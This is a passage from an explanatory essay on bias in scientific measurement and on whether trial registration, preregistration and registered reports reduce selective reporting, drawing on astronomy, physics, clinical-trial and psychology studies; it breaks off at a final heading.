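The Large Magellanic Cloud is a small galaxy close to our own, and astronomers use it to calibrate the distances of galaxies farther away. They express its distance as a *distance modulus*, a logarithmic scale on which a difference of 0.1 is about 5% in distance. Before 2001, published values ranged from 18.1 to 18.8, or roughly 136,000 to 188,000 light years, and varied far more than their error bars implied. Then the Hubble Space Telescope Key Project, a large programme to measure cosmic distances, adopted 18.50 ± 0.10, or about 163,000 light years.

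Schaefer (2007), in *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures*, examined 31 papers dated after 2002. Twelve of their values should have fallen within half an error bar of 18.50, but 21 did. A test comparing the whole distribution with the expected bell curve gave a probability of 0.23%. The χ² was less remarkable, at 20.3 for 31 degrees of freedom, because three outliers contributed 14 of the 20.3. Schaefer argues that a few outliers can keep a χ² test from detecting a tight cluster. That is a good reason to prefer the other test, but he chose it after he had already noticed the clustering in a smaller compilation.

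To find the cause, Schaefer turned to the Small Magellanic Cloud. Astronomers measure its distance in much the same way, but the Key Project had not covered it. He calculated how many error bars each measurement lay from a reference value and took the median. For correct, independent measurements, the median should be 0.68.

| Period | Large Magellanic Cloud | Small Magellanic Cloud |
|---|---|---|
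| Before the change (to 1999) | 1.24 | 1.0 |
| During the change (2000–2002) | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| After the change (2003–2007) | 0.43 | 1.2 |

Better methods should have affected the measurements of both galaxies, but only those of the galaxy with a famous published value changed. Schaefer concludes that astronomers were following the Key Project. The comparison is well designed, but its last entry for the Small Magellanic Cloud is based on only five measurements.

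*Clustering of Local Group distances* (de Grijs, Wicker and Bono, 2014) compiled 233 distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud published between 1990 and 2013 and reached a different conclusion. Of these, 37 from 2001 to 2009 used Cepheids (stars whose pulsation reveals their true brightness) or similar stars. At least 22 of the 37 drew on one public catalogue, OGLE II, and many also shared calibrations. Schaefer had dismissed the catalogue as a cause because it came out well before the change. De Grijs and colleagues reply that it appeared in convenient form in 1999 and that papers using it would have taken another year and a half to two years to be published.

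Schaefer and de Grijs and colleagues also disagree about what makes measurements independent. Schaefer counted 29 of his 31 papers as completely independent, largely because they calibrated their stars in different ways. De Grijs and colleagues emphasise the overlap in stars and calibrations. Their explanation is at least as plausible as Schaefer's, since the overlap is documented and would reduce scatter without anyone steering results toward earlier values. But it does not explain why the results for the Small Magellanic Cloud were different. De Grijs and colleagues also accept that some bias may remain, and even attribute the earlier split between "short" distances near 18.3 and "long" ones near 18.6 to publication bias.

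No jump followed in this case. In 2013 a team measured the distance geometrically, using pairs of stars that eclipse each other, and got 18.493, with a systematic error of 0.047. Schaefer disputed that result too, but if it is right, any bandwagon effect after 2001 pushed results towards the correct value. The harm would then be the false impression that many independent teams had confirmed that value.

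### A comparison of 41,000 measurements

These cases are memorable partly because they are extreme. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, took a broader sample, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, with values x₁ and x₂ and error bars u₁ and u₂, he calculated

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

which is the disagreement in units of the combined error.

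| Field | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Pairs of measurements more than five error bars apart were about 40,000 times as common in particle physics as a bell curve predicts. Bailey found these heavy tails in every field, and in most fields, dropping results from before 2000 did not reduce the tails. Such large differences were even more common for seven fundamental constants than for particle physics as a whole, at 7.8% of pairs. A large jump in a constant's published value is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that researchers had been following earlier results. The early speed-of-light results are more suspicious because they agreed so closely and were all wrong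 in the same direction.

Bailey also found that two physics measurements were more likely to agree if they had appeared close together in time. Medical results showed no such pattern. He concludes that either expectations or common methods bias physics measurements, but he cannot tell which from his data. A 2007 study by Jeng had used nearly the same method on 53,322 pairs of particle measurements, but it excluded the 20% of the data that disagreed most, which suppressed the heaviest tails.

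In the laboratory comparisons, several laboratories measure the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. These laboratories disagreed most, as one would expect if knowing the answer makes scientists agree. But many of the comparisons involve difficult chemistry, which could also explain the disagreement. Extreme disagreements were rarest in the study when six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as length and mass, so not knowing the answer does not alone cause large disagreements.

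### Stopping when the answer looks right

Birge's explanation for the speed-of-light results was that a precise experiment begins with many instrumental faults, which put its result far from the accepted value, and the investigator looks for them until the result comes close. "Then he stops!", Birge wrote. He may have contributed to the problem by suggesting 299,776 km/s in 1934, before most of the measurements that seemed to confirm it.

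Looking only for errors that would move a result toward the expected value can produce a wrong answer even if every correction is right. Suppose the true value is 100 but everyone believes it is 90. An apparatus has five faults that each raise the reading by 2 and five that each lower it by 2, so it reads 100. The team thinks this is too high and looks for faults that raise the reading. It finds and properly corrects all five, then publishes 90, although the uncorrected reading was right. The historian Peter Galison suspects that something similar happened to Einstein and de Haas, who may have removed the errors that raised their measured value of g and left those that lowered it.

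There is some direct evidence that people check unwelcome results more carefully. Nichols and Hull, who made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light, reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Later physicists found several mistakes in the calculation, including logarithms to the wrong base, and correcting them widened the gap to 10%. Jeng suggests that Nichols and Hull would probably have checked their arithmetic more carefully if the mistakes had spoiled the agreement. Jeng also cites a 1978 review of 21 psychology studies, which compared observers' notes with mechanical records. About two-thirds of the observers' recording errors favoured their own hypothesis, compared with the half expected by chance.

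These examples make Birge's explanation plausible, but they do not show that it accounts for any particular cluster of measurements. Shared mistakes can also make measurements cluster. At LEP, a large particle collider near Geneva, current leaking from passing trains disturbed the magnets and affected measurements of the mass of the Z boson, a subatomic particle. Nobody suspected this for the first five years. Experiments that relied on the same magnets could agree with one another and all be wrong, even if every team worked honestly.

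Klein and Roodman call the historical evidence "circumstantial" because nobody knows what the experimenters were thinking. Papers give the final value, but usually not the values a team saw along the way or what made it stop looking for mistakes. Private records occasionally show some of this. Robert Millikan, who measured the electron's charge using charged oil drops, wrote that his paper included every drop from 60 consecutive days. His notebooks show that he left some out, often after calculating their charge, and a few only because the answer was too far from what he expected. Without such records, nobody can correct for the bias afterwards, which is the argument for preventing it with blind analysis.

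## Clinical trial registries: trial results before and after registration

For new drugs in the United States, there is a full record of the work behind published results, which physicists seldom have for a published constant. A company seeking approval for a drug must register its supporting trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the results of those planned analyses along with the raw data, which FDA statisticians check. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with the journal articles about the same trials.

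| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 94% of those published appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials to be positive.

The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journal articles than in the FDA's files. Their average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.45) and 0.31 in the files (0.27 to 0.35). The FDA's figures for the published trials alone gave 0.37, so the absence of the unpublished trials explains roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap. The other 0.04 came from articles that reported better results than the FDA had for the same trials. Turner and colleagues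 could not tell whether companies had withheld the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

These companies had all committed in writing to a main outcome. In 11 trials that outcome showed no significant benefit, and the article presented a different, positive result as if it were the main one. Nine of the 11 articles left out the planned result. The plans protected the FDA from selective reporting but gave little protection to doctors, who could not easily see them. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team had to use paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests.

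### How a public registry works

The largest public registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine maintains. The first entry for a trial lists its title, design, main outcomes, timeline, eligibility criteria, locations and sponsor. Few entries also include a complete analysis plan, according to *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023).

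The ICMJE, the medical journal editors' committee, requires registration by the time the first patient enrols, while US law allows another 21 days. Sponsors of trials that the law covers must also post results within 12 months of the *primary completion date*, when researchers collect the last data on a main outcome.

Investigators can change an entry at any time, and they often do. The registry keeps every version, so a reader can see what the team planned before the first patient enrolled. But the main page shows only the latest version, so a reader who doesn't open the history may miss a change to the main outcome.

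A registry is useful even when its entries contain little detail. Suppose journals have published 12 trials of a drug. A reader can't tell from the journals alone whether researchers ran 12 trials or 20. If the registry lists 20, anyone can identify the other eight, check whether they should have finished, and ask the sponsors for the results. The blog Absolutely Maybe reports that Isabelle Boutron, who studies research methods, calls this "collective accountability". Readers can't find unpublished trials this way if nobody registered them.

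Congress provided for ClinicalTrials.gov in a 1997 law, and the site opened in 2000, but registrations lagged at first. In 2004 the ICMJE announced that its journals would require registration. Trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 had to register before recruiting, and trials already under way had until 13 September. The registration rate rose by 73% in five months, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the antidepressant study. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 legally required registration for many trials and added a database of results.

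### Late registration and missing results

The journal editors' rule is more than twenty years old, but many researchers still do not follow it. *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, covers a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Researchers registered 69 of them on time, or 53% (44% to 62%). They registered another 27 late, typically by almost two years, and 28 articles did not mention registration. Of the 60 trials without timely registration that the team checked against journal policies, 24 appeared in journals whose instructions required it. Still, 53% is a large improvement on the 21% that an earlier analysis found for trials published between 2005 and 2017.

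*Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, a National Library of Medicine study by Nelson, Tse and colleagues, gives a somewhat higher figure. It found a registration number in 83% of 434 articles from mid-2024. In a subset of 100 trials with registration numbers, 23 had registered late. These figures imply that about 64% of the trials registered on time.

Posting results is a separate duty from registering a trial, and sponsors neglect it more. According to the University of Oxford tracker in the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, the US law on posting results took full effect only for trials whose results were due after January 2018, and the FDA does not publicly track compliance. Decker and Ottaviani examined about 50,700 finished mid- and late-stage drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2023 and found results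 for 43.5%, though the law does not apply to all of these trials.

The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA sent its first notice of noncompliance only in April 2021. By April 2023 it had sent four notices and collected no fines, though it could have imposed more than $5 billion. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that the companies Duchesnay and Addex received notices in October 2026. Compliance is also poor in Europe, where the law is newer. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, describes an academic study which found that half of all medicine trials there were violating the law. Twenty health groups complained to the European regulator in June, and in July it announced measures to improve reporting.

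### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

The most striking evidence that registration changed results comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). Kaplan and Irvin looked for every large trial that the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded between 1970 and 2012 to test a drug or dietary supplement against cardiovascular disease in adults. They counted trials with direct costs above $500,000 a year as large, found 55, and recalculated each result in the same way.

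| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |
| Article named a main outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Article accounted for patients in a flow diagram | 5 | 14 |
| On ClinicalTrials.gov before publication | 0 | 25 |

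If there had been no real change, a drop this large would be very unlikely (p = 0.0005). Kaplan and Irvin checked several explanations other than registration:

- Later trials might have compared treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos, which are easier to beat. But the share using placebos hardly changed.
- Companies might have become less involved, since their involvement tends to favour positive results. In fact, 23 of the 25 later trials had some company funding or free medication. Articles from before 2000 did not disclose such support consistently, so the earlier share is unknown.
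- Publication bias would have to have weakened a great deal to explain the drop, and there was little of it to begin with among trials this expensive. An earlier NHLBI analysis found that 97% of them reached publication. Kaplan and Irvin's own figure was 88%.
- The supply of good new drugs might have dried up. However, nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied and the FDA had already approved.

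Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Without registration, those teams might have been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results. About half the later trials could then have reported success, close to the 57% of earlier trials that did.

A change in the outcomes that trials measured cannot account for the drop. Many early trials measured blood pressure, cholesterol or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing heart attacks. But the drop also appears among trials in the published list whose main outcome was death, heart attack, stroke or a similar event. Roughly 7 of 14 of these showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

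The main weakness of the comparison is that it cannot separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000, because every later trial was registered before publication and no earlier trial was. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less for a new treatment to add, and new reporting standards came in. Researchers had initiated most of the earlier trials themselves, whereas the NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge all this and say that they cannot show causation. The Incidental Economist's *Pre-registration of clinical trials is associated with fewer positive findings*, a blog post about the study, nevertheless took the drop as strong evidence for registration.

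Another problem is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was entered in a registry before publication, even if enrolment had already begun. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so most of these teams had probably chosen their main outcomes before they could register them. A late entry could still discourage a team from changing the outcome when writing the article, but it is a weaker constraint than the journal editors' 2005 requirement to register before enrolment.

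It is also hard to attribute the whole drop to registration. If registration explained all of it, flexible reporting must have produced about six in seven of the earlier benefits. Yet three of those 17 benefits were reductions in deaths from any cause, which are hard to reinterpret. Registration may have contributed, but better care and different trials probably did too.

### Registered and unregistered trials from the same period

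Comparing trials from the same years removes most of the effect of time. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) did this in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, using meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same treatment. They started with 67 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews, containing 322 trials. For each meta-analysis, they divided the odds ratio from trials without timely registration by the odds ratio from trials with it. An odds ratio below 1 meant that the treatment helped, so a result below 1 meant that trials without timely registration found larger benefits.

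The combined ratio of odds ratios was 0.81 (0.65 to 1.02), based on the 32 meta-analyses (165 trials) that contained both properly registered trials and others. For example, if the properly registered trials of a drug gave an odds ratio of 0.80, a 20% reduction in the odds of a bad outcome, the others would give 0.80 × 0.81 = 0.65, a 35% reduction. That would be a serious exaggeration, but the interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Three other ways of dividing the trials gave ratios between 0.84 and 0.86, and each interval also included 1. The properly registered trials were much larger, with a median of 242 patients against 87 for unregistered trials. Small trials often report larger effects for reasons unrelated to registration, and Dechartres and colleagues had too few trials to adjust for size.

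Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017), in *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, used a larger sample of 1,122 trials published in December 2012, and did adjust for trial size, funding and several design features. Findings were positive in 52.1% of the registered trials and 60.9% of the unregistered ones. After adjustment, registered trials were 0.87 times as likely to have positive findings (0.78 to 0.98), which Odutayo and colleagues describe as little evidence of a difference.

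The figures also give a reason to doubt that registration caused even this difference. Of the trials registered on time, 52.3% had positive results, compared with 52.0% of those registered late. If committing to an outcome in advance caused the difference, the rate for late trials should have been closer to the rate for unregistered ones. The difference may instead arise because teams that register at all are more careful.

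Two comparisons within single specialties found no significant difference between properly registered trials and others in how often results were positive. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* found positive results in 67% of 222 trials with timely registration and 73% of 848 others (odds ratio 0.77, 0.56 to 1.06). *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* examined 169 acupuncture trials and found significant results in 58% of those properly registered and 51% of the rest.

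#### Results just above the threshold

A count of positive trials includes both genuine successes and p-hacked ones. Decker and Ottaviani looked for signs of p-hacking directly. They collected 10,120 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and converted each into a z-score, which measures how many standard errors a result is from no effect. The 5% significance threshold corresponds to a z-score of 1.96. Without selective reporting, results just above 1.96 should be about as common as results just below it.

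Among the 3,604 trials registered by their start date, results were about equally common just above and just below the significance threshold. Among the 1,206 trials registered later, results were 54% more common just above the threshold than just below. The excess came mainly from trials registered very late and did not appear in secondary outcomes, where researchers have less to gain from significance. Both details fit p-hacking or selective reporting better than they fit a general difference in trial quality.

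Decker and Ottaviani then counted results within 0.2 of the threshold, which allowed them to adjust for other features of the trials. In the late group, 63.3% of these results were significant. The share was 8.6 percentage points lower in the trials that registered on time, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 15 points. When they compared only trials by the same sponsor, the gap was 10 to 12 points but less certain, and that gap disappears or changes sign with a window of 0.1 instead of 0.2. The data come from unusually open sponsors, since only 9.5% of eligible trials had posted an exact p-value for a main outcome.

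The pattern may depend on who runs the trial. Guzman, Jelveh and Kogut, in *The Unfolding SPIRIT of Science*, analysed 10,072 p-values and found little sign of p-hacking in company trials but evidence of it in academic ones. Odutayo and colleagues found that registered trials had fewer positive results than unregistered ones only when they had no company funding (risk ratio 0.75, against 1.03 with company funding), but the difference between the two groups was barely significant and did not hold up in further checks. Registration may add less for companies because they already have to give the FDA a trial plan.

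#### Why the comparisons disagree

The two kinds of evidence suggest very different effect sizes. If registration multiplied the chance of a positive result by 0.87, as in the 2012 sample, the share of successful heart trials would have fallen from 57% to about 50%, but it fell to 8%.

The before-and-after comparison probably overstates the effect of registration, because it includes the effects of everything else that changed. The comparisons within a period could understate it. By 2012 even teams that did not register were working under stricter reporting standards and facing reviewers who knew about selective reporting, and many trials counted as registered had registered late. Odutayo and colleagues also classified trials by the main outcome in the article, so a trial would count as positive if its team had replaced a failed registered outcome with a successful one. They suspect that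 reviewers and editors do not routinely compare articles with registry entries.

Published trials are also an incomplete sample. Journals published 76% of the anaesthesiology trials that were registered on time, compared with 46% of the others. If the unpublished trials were mostly negative, part of registration's benefit would be that more negative trials are published, whether or not anyone analyses their data differently. Measuring that benefit requires a list of all the trials, published or not, as in the antidepressant study.

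### The newer antidepressants

The 2022 follow-up by Turner and colleagues applied the same method to 30 trials, with 13,747 patients, of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published in agreement with the FDA's judgment, up from 11% for the older drugs. The average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's files (0.18 to 0.30) and 0.29 in the journals (0.23 to 0.36). The journals therefore exaggerated the effect by 0.05, or about 21% of the FDA's figure, compared with 0.10, or about 32%, for the older drugs. The exaggeration disappeared in a second analysis restricted to doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but the FDA approves doses partly because they did well in trials.

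Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part, but they also mention lawsuits and the publicity that followed their first study. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, and with only four drugs, a few companies' decisions can determine the result.

Their list of 30 trials gives a registry number for 22, all of which were published in a journal in some form. Of the eight without a number, six were not. Five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the pattern could reflect the history of one product more than the effect of registration.

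Registration did not guarantee an accurate report, either. Two registered trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, each found no significant benefit. Their results appeared only in a joint article, which pooled them and used a different method from the planned main analysis to account for patients who dropped out. The pooled result was significant. Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures for the planned analyses and found an effect of 0.10 (−0.08 to 0.28), which is compatible with no benefit.

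## Registered reports and preregistration in psychology: comparisons with ordinary papers

Trial registries don't require anyone to review the plan a team enters, and a journal can still reject the finished paper because it finds the result dull. Registered reports, which psychology journals began to offer in 2013, are meant to fix both problems. The same journals also publish ordinary papers, so researchers can compare the two.

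### From plan to published article

1. *First-stage review.* The authors send the journal an introduction, hypotheses, methods, an analysis plan and any pilot results. Reviewers can still ask for changes to the experiment itself, because nobody has run it yet. This stage takes about nine weeks on average, according to the Center for Open Science, not counting the time authors spend on revisions.
2. *Acceptance in principle.* The journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. The authors then usually deposit the approved plan in a repository.
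3. *Data collection.* The authors run the study and carry out the planned analyses. They may add others, but must put them in a separate section labelled as exploratory.
4. *Second-stage review.* The authors return the paper with results and a discussion. *Registered Reports Guidelines*, a set of instructions for one such scheme, asks reviewers to check that the hypotheses have not changed, that the authors kept to the procedure, and that any added analyses are sound.

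At the second stage, reviewers may not reconsider whether the study was worth doing. The journal may reject a paper because its experiment did not work, but only if the experiment fails a test that does not depend on the hypothesis. Suppose a team wants to know whether caffeine improves memory for lists of words. The plan could require that people who drink no caffeine remember between 20% and 80% of the words. If they remember nearly all of them, the experiment has no room to detect an improvement, and the journal can reject the paper without considering caffeine's effect.

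Instead of fixing every step in advance, authors can register a decision tree, such as one analysis if the data are roughly bell-shaped and another if they are not. The Center for Open Science calls for at least 90% power for every planned test, so that a negative result is informative. Some researchers with small budgets or expensive methods cannot use the format because of this.

### The record of a parapsychology journal

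Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, described most of this procedure in a 1974 lecture. He had helped to found the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, the early adopter mentioned above. *Registered reports: an early example and analysis* (Wiseman et al., 2019) compared 25 papers that the journal had reviewed in advance with 35 that it had not. An assistant removed the front pages, which showed the type of paper, so that the two scorers did not know which were which.

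In the ordinary papers, 66 of 232 tests were significant, or 28.4% (95% confidence interval 21.5% to 36.4%). In the papers reviewed in advance, 11 of 131 were, or 8.4% (4.0% to 16.8%). The difference did not depend on the kind of psychic power under study or on the year.

Parapsychology is a useful test case because most scientists think psychic powers do not exist. If they are right, about 5% of properly conducted tests should be significant. The rest of psychology has no such benchmark, because nobody can say how many of its hypotheses are true. In parapsychology papers that were reviewed in advance, the share of significant results is compatible with 5%, but in ordinary parapsychology papers it is not.

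However, authors chose whether to submit a plan, and those who did may have run better experiments. As far as Wiseman and colleagues know, the journal did not keep the plans, so nobody can check whether the authors followed them.

### Registered reports and ordinary papers in psychology

The best-known comparison is *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021). It covered the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers containing a phrase such as "test the hypothesis". The results at least partly supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

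The 96% success rate in ordinary papers seems too high to be honest. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had 90% power, only 90% of the tests would be significant, and median power in psychology is nearer to the 36% that Ulrich and Miller cite. Counting partial support as success raises the rate somewhat, since a hypothesis with several tests has several chances. But ordinary papers probably also leave out many failures, through unpublished studies, flexible analysis or hypotheses written after the results. The 44% rate in registered reports is unremarkable, since studies with 90% power and a 5% significance threshold would produce it if about 46% of their hypotheses were true.

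One of several other explanations for the gap is that many early registered reports were replications. A replication of a doubtful finding is more likely to fail than a test of a promising new idea. Journals had long been reluctant to publish repeats of earlier work, and some psychologists saw the new format as a way round this. *Registered Reports* (Nosek and Lakens, 2014) introduced a special issue of *Social Psychology* with 15 articles in the format, all replications of important findings.

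Scheel presented an earlier version of the comparison in a 2019 conference talk, *Positive result rates in psychology*. In that sample, 42 of 68 registered reports were replications, compared with none of 142 ordinary papers. Among the registered reports, the positive rate was 36% for replications and 54% for the 26 original studies, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .11). In the final sample, according to the preprint of *An excess of positive results*, leaving out direct replications raised the rate for registered reports only from 44% to 50%. Direct replications therefore account for about 6 of the 52 percentage points between registered reports and ordinary papers.

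Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, since a promise to publish regardless of the result is most useful to someone who expects a negative one. Nobody has measured how often this happens, though one could ask experts to rate the plausibility of hypotheses from both kinds of paper without telling them which kind each came from. Such choices could explain why the rate of positive results in registered reports is as low as 44%, but not the more surprising rate of 96% in ordinary papers.

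#### A closer match

The ordinary papers in that comparison came from across psychology, and Scheel and colleagues examined only one hypothesis per paper. O'Mahony's doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), improved on both points. She matched each of 170 registered reports from psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, as similar as possible in topic, design and population. She then coded every hypothesis she could find. Some papers had none, which left 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary papers.

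On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper. They fully supported 35% and 62%, respectively.

The gap is 32 percentage points, compared with 52 in the earlier study. Most of the change is in the ordinary papers, perhaps because authors put their most successful hypothesis first. The newer study did not match papers on whether they were replications or how plausible their hypotheses were, so these differences could still explain the gap. But differences between journals or topics are no longer a likely cause.

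#### Whether the negative results come from poor studies

An experiment can also fail because the researchers ran it badly, and a team with a guaranteed publication might take less care. Soderberg and colleagues tested this by asking 353 scientists to rate published registered reports and ordinary papers on 19 qualities, after removing some of the signs of each paper's format. The registered reports got higher average ratings on all 19. The difference was large for rigour and overall quality, but for novelty and creativity it was small enough that it could be due to chance. Raters who had doubts about the format gave similar ratings.

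The ratings are opinions, and the raters could sometimes have guessed the format. Still, they make it unlikely that carelessness explains the negative results, and they count against the common worry that advance review makes research unimaginative. They do not show whether the format made the studies better, since careful researchers may be more likely to choose it.

### Effect sizes with and without preregistration

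If ordinary papers contain mostly successes, their effects should also be too large, for the reason given earlier with small samples. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, compared 900 effects drawn at random from papers without preregistration with 93 from all the preregistered papers they could find. Where possible, they converted each effect into a correlation, r, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The median r was 0.36 in the ordinary papers and 0.16 in the preregistered ones. Squaring r gives the share of variation in one quantity that goes with the other, which is 13% for the ordinary median and less than 3% for the preregistered one.

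The two sets of papers differed in other ways, most importantly in study design. Experiments that compare the same people under different conditions give larger effects than those that compare different people, because differences between individuals don't affect the comparison.

| Median correlation | Not preregistered | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Different people compared | 0.34 | 0.12 |
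| Same people compared | 0.38 | 0.31 |

About design, 71% of the preregistered studies compared different groups of people, against 43% of the ordinary studies. The average correlation was 0.21 in the preregistered studies and 0.40 in the ordinary ones. Schäfer and Schwarz also give averages for each design, which allow a rough correction. With the same mix of designs as the ordinary studies, the preregistered studies would have averaged about 0.26, so design explains about a quarter of the gap.

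Replications are a bigger difficulty, since they made up 55% of the preregistered studies. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Reviewers assessed each plan in advance, and the samples were large enough to give a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. The replications found a significant result in the same direction for 55% of the claims. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, almost the same proportional drop as Schäfer and Schwarz found.

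Each replication tested the same claim as the original, so this drop cannot come from researchers saving their doubtful ideas for a stricter format. Some of the drop was inevitable because the project selected only claims with positive results, but the same selection inflates effects in the ordinary literature. The comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz therefore supports the view that published effects in psychology are too large. It is weaker evidence that preregistering a *new* study makes its reported effect smaller, since a sample made up largely of replications would have small effects anyway.

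### Preregistration without a promise to publish

Only 16 of the 93 papers in that sample described themselves as registered reports. For the rest, researchers had deposited a plan and then submitted the finished paper to a journal in the usual way. Preregistration alone is far more common than the full format and takes much less work, so it matters whether it is effective.

The most careful comparison in psychology excluded registered reports. The researchers took 193 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from a journal or a $1,000 prize from the Center for Open Science. They paired each with a non-preregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. They expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered studies, but found neither. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The median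 effect sizes, measured as correlations, were 0.28 and 0.30. The averages were further apart, at 0.29 and 0.36, but the difference could be due to chance.

The preregistered studies did differ in their planning. Researchers had calculated how many participants they needed in 55% of them, compared with 23% of the others, and the median sample was 216 people rather than 116. Larger samples give more true positives, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size made no difference.

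The method of counting is a more serious problem. For the preregistered studies, the researchers counted the results that matched a registered hypothesis. The ordinary studies had no such list, so the researchers counted nearly every result in the results section, including some that the authors may never have meant as tests. That probably lowered the rate for ordinary studies, which was 79% in Schäfer and Schwarz's sample and 96% in Scheel and colleagues' sample. The estimate for effect sizes is also imprecise. Its 99% confidence interval runs from correlations 0.12 lower in preregistered studies to 0.04 higher, and a difference of 0.12 would be a third of the average effect in the ordinary studies.

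Economists often register their experiments without saying how they will analyse the data. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined whether this detail matters in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, using 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias, but there were signs of less of both when researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan.

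#### What could reconcile the results

| Comparison | What the authors did in advance | Positive with this practice | Positive in ordinary papers | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman and colleagues | Early form of registered report | 8% | 28% | All formal hypotheses |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered report | 44% | 96% | First hypothesis |
| O'Mahony | Registered report | 46% | 78% | All hypotheses, average per paper |
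| Schäfer and Schwarz | Mostly plain preregistration | 64% | 79% | First result on the main question |
| The 193 pairs | Plain preregistration | 69% | 68% | Registered hypotheses; nearly all results in ordinary papers |

The gap with ordinary papers is wide for registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known, and narrow or absent for papers that were only preregistered. The simplest explanation is that preregistration alone still lets journals select papers by their results and lets authors drop a disappointing study without submitting it.

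That choice alone could produce the figure for the 193 preregistered studies. Suppose 100 teams preregister, follow their plans exactly and get 45 positive results, about the rate in registered reports. If journals publish all 45 but only 21 of the 55 negative studies, then 68% of the published studies are positive, although no team p-hacked. A reader could detect this by counting the plans that never led to a paper, as one can with a trial registry, but not from the papers alone.

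Vague plans and departures from plans are other possible reasons, and the economics results support the first. In a registered report, reviewers can send back a vague plan at the first stage and look for departures at the second. Registered reports combine these safeguards with the promise to publish, so the available comparisons cannot separate their effects.

At least 13 journals offer *results-blind review*, a format between ordinary papers and registered reports that could help separate the effects of publication bias from those of p-hacking. The authors already have their results, but reviewers and editors don't see them until after deciding whether to accept the paper. This prevents journals from selecting papers by result, but authors can still p-hack. If these papers reported negative results as often as registered reports do, publication bias would be the main reason ordinary papers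 report fewer. If their rate were closer to that of ordinary papers, the authors' own choices would matter more.

### A retracted paper about rigour

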